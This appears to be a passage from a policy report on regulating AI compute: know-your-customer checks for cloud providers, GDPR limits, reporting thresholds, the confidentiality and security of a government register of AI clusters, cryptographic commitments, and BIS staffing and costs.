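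For a customer renting 1,000 H100s for $22 million a year, even a $4,500 review adds only 0.02 percent to the bill. But a $39 check on a customer renting a $10-a-month server uses up almost four months of the provider's revenue from that customer, so the provider would either raise its prices or stop accepting small foreign customers.

Banks have often refused or dropped whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one's risk, a practice known as de-risking. One reason is that the fine for accepting a criminal can be much larger than the revenue lost by rejecting an honest customer. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported banking problems such as delayed transfers. Banks' compliance duties probably explain only part of this, since the Treasury Department found in 2023 that profitability was the main reason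 for de-risking.

Data center operators face a similar incentive under the 2026 rule. A Singaporean startup founded by Chinese emigrants might look risky even if it has no parent company in China. An operator could avoid the work of vetting it and the legal exposure by turning it away, and the startup might never learn why. BIS could reduce this problem by publishing clear criteria for clearing a customer and giving legal protection to operators that follow them. The Coalition asked for such safe harbors in 2024.

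The usefulness of bank reporting is hard to measure. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, a median of 4 percent of such reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. This figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, but it suggests that most reports lead to no further action.

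Cloud checks could flag fewer honest customers for each front company they catch if they covered only the largest customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of which are front companies, and its check catches 90 percent of the fronts but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 fronts and about 10,000 honest customers. If the provider checked only its 1,000 largest customers, 20 of which were fronts, it would flag 18 fronts and about 10 honest customers. These numbers are invented, but the effect holds whenever fronts are more common among large customers than small ones.

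### European data protection law

The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the two-year retention period was inconsistent with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and delete it when they no longer need it. This is partly right, but European law does not generally prohibit KYC records, and it requires banks to keep theirs for five years after a customer leaves.

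The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. An American reporting duty would not qualify, so an American provider with customers in Germany would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest that it could show outweighed the customers' privacy. Article 48 also restricts companies from handing over data on the order of a foreign court or agency, unless an international agreement or another part of the GDPR allows the transfer.

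The GDPR covers only personal data. That excludes the number of chips that Siemens rents but includes the names of its contact persons and of a smaller customer's individual owners. A separate law, the Data Act, requires cloud providers to guard against unlawful foreign government access to nonpersonal data held in the EU. An American demand for European customers' usage records could therefore meet resistance even if it excluded all names.

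The EU's Court of Justice has also limited what governments can publish or make companies store. In 2022 it struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public, because the rule interfered too much with the owners' privacy, but authorities could still use the registers. In 2014 it had annulled a directive that made telecommunications companies keep everyone's traffic data, partly because the directive covered people with no link to serious crime. A European register of AI clusters could probably list companies publicly and give only officials the names of the individuals behind them, but a duty to log every cloud user would be much harder to defend.

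### Do high thresholds spare individuals?

Supporters of customer checks reply to most of these objections that ordinary people don't rent enough computing to be affected. Egan and Heim also designed their scheme so that a provider wouldn't have to look at customers' code or data. They warn that requirements that significantly affect privacy would probably provoke a backlash from industry. Heim and colleagues add that providers already collect much of the identifying information for billing.

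The reply doesn't help the January 2024 proposal, because its identity checks had no threshold. For schemes that do have one, whether the reply works depends on where the threshold is set. The table uses the earlier assumptions that an H100 performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Threshold in operations | H100-hours | Rental cost | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
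| 10²⁶ | 28 million | $69 million | A few dozen companies |
| 10²⁴ | 280,000 | $690,000 | Startups and well-funded university groups |
| 10²² | 2,800 | $6,900 | A graduate student with a small grant |

The reply is correct for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but wrong for 10²², the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would monitor training. The pressure to lower the threshold is strong, since DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A fixed threshold also becomes cheaper to reach over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $22,000 in ten years.

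The same thing happened to the bank reports in *Shultz*. The threshold is still $10,000, but that was worth more than $60,000 in today's money in 1974, so inflation has extended the reports to much smaller transactions without any vote in Congress or new ruling on the concern that Powell and Blackmun raised. A cloud rule could avoid this by requiring officials to justify the threshold again every few years.

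High thresholds also leave some people's personal information exposed. A provider would hold the names, and perhaps the home addresses, of a large customer's beneficial owners. If the customer sells access to a chatbot, officials might also want to know who uses it, so a single large rental could lead them to seek information about millions of users unless the rule explicitly excluded those users.

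The obvious way to catch evaders who split their orders among providers is to check smaller customers. This would hardly affect individuals if evaders rented 700 H100s from each provider, because customers of that size are companies that spend over $15 million a year. But catching evaders who rented 16 chips at a time would require checking university laboratories and small startups too.

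## Keeping reported data secret, and the cost of running a register

A government that collected all the data covered by these proposals would have a single file showing where the advanced chips are, who uses them and how well they are guarded. The file would be dangerous if hostile people obtained it. Someone would also have to pay staff to read it.

### What the file would be worth

A rival would learn most from an owner's plans for new clusters and its customer list. Under the 2024 reporting proposal, owners would have told BIS every quarter about clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. A rival with that information could bid for the same chips or power. If it also knew how much each customer rented and when their contracts ended, it could tailor offers to those customers and make them before the contracts came up for renewal.

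Thieves might want the hardware. An eight-chip H100 server holds $272,000 worth of chips at their release price and weighs about 130 kg, so ten would fit in a truck. A chip register would be more useful to a thief than a list of data centers, because it would include warehouses and shipments, which usually have fewer guards.

An enemy state could use the register as a target list. Satellite images and permits already reveal the largest sites, so the state would learn little about those. But it would learn which of a cloud company's many similar buildings is used to train a frontier model or serve the armed forces, which outsiders rarely know.

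| Information | Who would want it most | Can outsiders get it now? | Sensible handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of a large site | Enemy states | Usually | Publish |
| Computing capacity | Rivals | Roughly, for large sites | Publish totals, or old figures |
| Serial numbers and shipments | Thieves and smugglers | No | Export officers only |
| Customers | Rivals and foreign intelligence | For a few famous sites | A few officials, for a stated reason |
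| Security measures | Thieves of model weights | No | Leave with the company and inspect there |

The last row is the strongest argument for collecting less. The 2024 proposal, as published in the Federal Register, would have required BIS to ask developers how they protected their training runs and model weights, physically and against hackers. BIS would then have held descriptions of the defenses at every leading American developer. An inspector could instead read each description at the company's office and record only whether the defenses were adequate.

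### Recent attacks and breaches

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted service for banks and other customers. No government register of AI clusters existed at the time, so a state evidently doesn't need one to find a big data center. Keeping addresses secret is therefore a weak defense against a state, though it might still help against a lone attacker or protect a small site.

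People may be easier targets than data centers. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". This is a reason to keep home addresses and the names of individual staff out of any public register, but a much weaker reason to hide the company's name.

Government computer systems have a worse record. In 2025 the federal courts confirmed attacks on their electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents as well as public ones. Press reports said investigators suspected Russia, and some courts went back to paper for their most sensitive filings. The same year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had read staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. The intruders reportedly had access for more than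 a year.

The closest precedent for a stolen register is a breach in January 2024, when hackers got into a tool that the government's own cybersecurity agency used to collect security plans from chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the companies that they might have.

The Commerce Department had similar trouble in 2023, when Chinese hackers read Secretary Raimondo's email. The next year, BIS proposed that companies send their quarterly notices to an email address. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Email was a poor choice because a mailbox accumulates years of filings that an intruder can take all at once.

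### Confidentiality law

American law protects industry filings fairly well from publication. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing confidential survey answers unless the President finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. BIS's regulations treat all such answers as confidential. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

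A separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, also provides for up to a year in prison and requires the official's dismissal. The penalties are heavier for leaks from EIA's statistical surveys, which can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but none of these penalties deters foreign hackers.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires BIS to withhold export license applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Another law protects the declarations exporters file for each shipment. But BIS must show license information to a relevant congressional committee if its chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee must then keep confidential filings secret unless its full membership votes otherwise. In July 2026 Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power,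 apparently this one, to demand information about the enforcement of AI chip controls.

A register created by a new law might have neither protection. It would then depend on the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked for each grocery store's annual income from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Many lower courts had also required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement.

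Under that test, an owner could probably block the release of a cluster's capacity if it had never announced the figure, but it would have little chance of blocking the release of an address that appears in a building permit. An agency normally has to notify the company before releasing information that might be exempt, and the company can sue to stop the release. A legislature that wants some fields to be public should therefore name them in the law, because otherwise each request for them could lead to a lawsuit.

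### Designs that limit the damage

The simplest design is a confidential government file. It is the best design for early warning and export enforcement because officials can search it, combine it with customs records and act quickly. But a breach would do more damage than with any other design, because the intruder would get all the reported data.

The government can inform the public without exposing individual sites by publishing totals from that file. Each total needs to cover enough owners that none can work out another's figure by subtracting its own, and the public has to trust the government's arithmetic.

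Tiered access shows each user only certain fields. The public might see the owner and the town, grid planners the power, export officers the serial numbers, and a few investigators the customers. Keeping the data in separate databases, joined only by random identifiers, would force a thief to break into several systems. But splitting the data hinders honest users. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report from Congress's auditors, found that BIS kept license information in multiple classified and unclassified systems that reviewers at other agencies couldn't readily search. GAO recommended giving them easy access to everything relevant. A tiered register would need a quick way for those reviewers to request a closed field, and a log of who opened it and why.

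A cryptographic commitment goes further by letting an owner lock in its declaration without showing it to anyone. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find two texts with the same code.

1. The owner writes its declaration, for example the address of a site, "60,000 H100s" and the date.
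2. It adds a long random number, computes the code for the whole text, and publishes only the code.
3. If officials later have grounds to ask, the owner gives them the declaration and the random number.
4. They compute the code again. If it matches, the owner hasn't changed the declaration since publishing the code.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival could take 1,000 likely sites, 200 round chip counts and five chip models, and compute the codes for all million combinations in about a second. A 256-bit random number makes this infeasible because the rival would have to guess that number too.

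An owner can also commit to each server separately. An inspector can then pick 30 entries at random and ask the owner to open only those, so the rest of the inventory stays hidden.

Another type of commitment lets the public check a total. For example, each owner could compute 2ᵐ × 3ʳ, where m is its number of chips in thousands and r is a random number, and publish the remainder after dividing the result by 23.

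| | m | r | 2ᵐ × 3ʳ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A | 3 | 4 | 648 | 4 |
| Owner B | 5 | 2 | 288 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 186,624 | 2 |

The government, which knows both entries, announces only the totals, 8 and 6. Anyone can multiply the two published remainders (4 × 12 = 48), divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which matches the bottom row. If the government had announced 7,000 chips with the same r, the check would have failed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because with numbers this small anyone could find a false m and r that pass. As with any published total, they also need many owners to keep each entry secret.

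Cryptographic commitments suit countries that don't trust each other. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed in 2019 that a state such as North Korea could commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites and reveal it in stages as negotiations progressed. China and the United States could do the same with AI clusters, without either having to give the other a full list of potential targets at the start.

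A cryptographic commitment prevents an owner from changing its report later, but doesn't show that the report was true. It also gives officials no early warning, because nobody can read the report until the owner opens the commitment. An owner could claim to have lost the random number needed to open it, so the rules would have to treat that as a refusal to report. For an American register, commitments make most sense as an addition to a confidential file, mainly for serial numbers and other details that officials rarely need.

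### What reporting would cost companies

BIS estimated that the 2024 proposal would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, which is the top of BIS's range, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost the owner of a $3.4 billion cluster about $33,000 a year.

For comparison, a March 2026 Federal Register notice estimates that 5,002 respondents will spend 8,945 hours on the written assurances that accompany some technology exports, or less than two hours each. The AI reports would take far longer because they include questions about models and safety tests.

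A lower threshold would require more reporting time in total, but still little per cluster. If each report took 8.7 hours, as EIA expects for its data center survey, annual reports on the roughly 1,800 clusters above 760 H100-equivalents would take about 16,000 hours. Reports on the 87,000 clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would take about 760,000 hours, and much of that work would fall to universities and small firms without compliance staff.

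The 2026 remote access rule works mostly through license applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) estimated that its standard application took 29.4 minutes. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but not to find out who ultimately controls a customer. A data center that had 20 large customers and spent 40 hours tracing the ownership of each would need 800 hours before it knew whether to apply. Morrison Foerster also tells operators to review their contracts and supply chains. Clear guidance from BIS would reduce this work, but Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, finds that the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry and emphasizing enforcement more.

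### Who would read the reports

The work for officials depends almost entirely on the threshold. Suppose an analyst spends two working days on each quarterly report and works 1,800 hours a year:

| Coverage | Reports a year | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 companies | 60 | About half of one |
| 1,800 clusters | 7,200 | 64 |
| 87,000 clusters | 348,000 | 3,100 |

The cluster counts are worldwide, so an American register would need perhaps three-quarters as many analysts, and software could do some of the checking. Even so, BIS could not staff a register at the lowest threshold. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, 52 of them vacant. Its licensing and regulatory unit had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, despite years of new controls on Russia and China. GAO found that BIS had not done a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016, so it may not know how many people a register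 would take.

Kessler (2026), the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked Congress to raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and the number of officials posted abroad from 25 to 65. Congress may not agree. BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026 (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), but the final figure was $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The request for 2027 is nearly twice that.

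The bureau also seems to be getting slower. License applications took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth below its average for 2019 to 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but she takes the application counts from BIS's own annual reports. The law firm Miller & Chevalier has less reason to attack the bureau, and its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* also reports slower processing, listing staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes.

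The remote access rule gives data centers until February 17, 2027 to get a license if they were already renting out more than the rule's limit to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and want to continue. If approval takes the average 62 days, they would have to apply by December 17, 2026, less than a month after the rule took effect. This is a new type of license that BIS decides case by case, so approval could easily take longer.

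Running a register takes skilled staff, whom money alone won't produce. They must notice when a site's declared chips don't match its power, trace shell companies through Chinese-language records, and judge whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a language model. The 2027 request includes 38 specialized engineers, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* describes their job as making license determinations and testifying in criminal cases. They would have little time left to read cluster reports. A register limited to the largest owners could operate with a handful of people with the right skills, perhaps borrowed from the Department of Energy, which runs large clusters of its own.

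### How much the public should see

The best argument for public access is that outsiders catch things officials miss or ignore. Aerial photographs revealed xAI's extra turbines in Memphis, and reporters found out much of what the public knows about Megaspeed. If owners had to publish the address and rough size of each large site, researchers could compare the entries with satellite images for free. That would make filing a false entry riskier, even if BIS was too busy to check it.

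Public access also lets people see whether the agency is doing its job. If the register were fully secret, nobody outside the government and a few congressional committees could tell whether officials were reading the reports or just storing them. BIS could publish the number of reports received, reports overdue and inspections without revealing anything about a particular company.

The case for secrecy is strongest for customers, future plans, serial numbers and security measures. Publishing these would help rivals, smugglers and thieves more than it would help residents or researchers. The case is weak for the names and addresses of large sites, because the buildings are visible and the states most able to attack them can already find them.

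The hardest decision is whether to publish each site's capacity. A current figure could reveal a developer's plans, but its commercial value falls quickly. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a two-year-old figure describes a market less than a tenth of today's size. The government could keep each site's capacity confidential for two years and then publish it automatically, with exceptions for military sites. Rivals would learn little from the old figures, but researchers could use them to check their own estimates and find out which owners had reported falsely.
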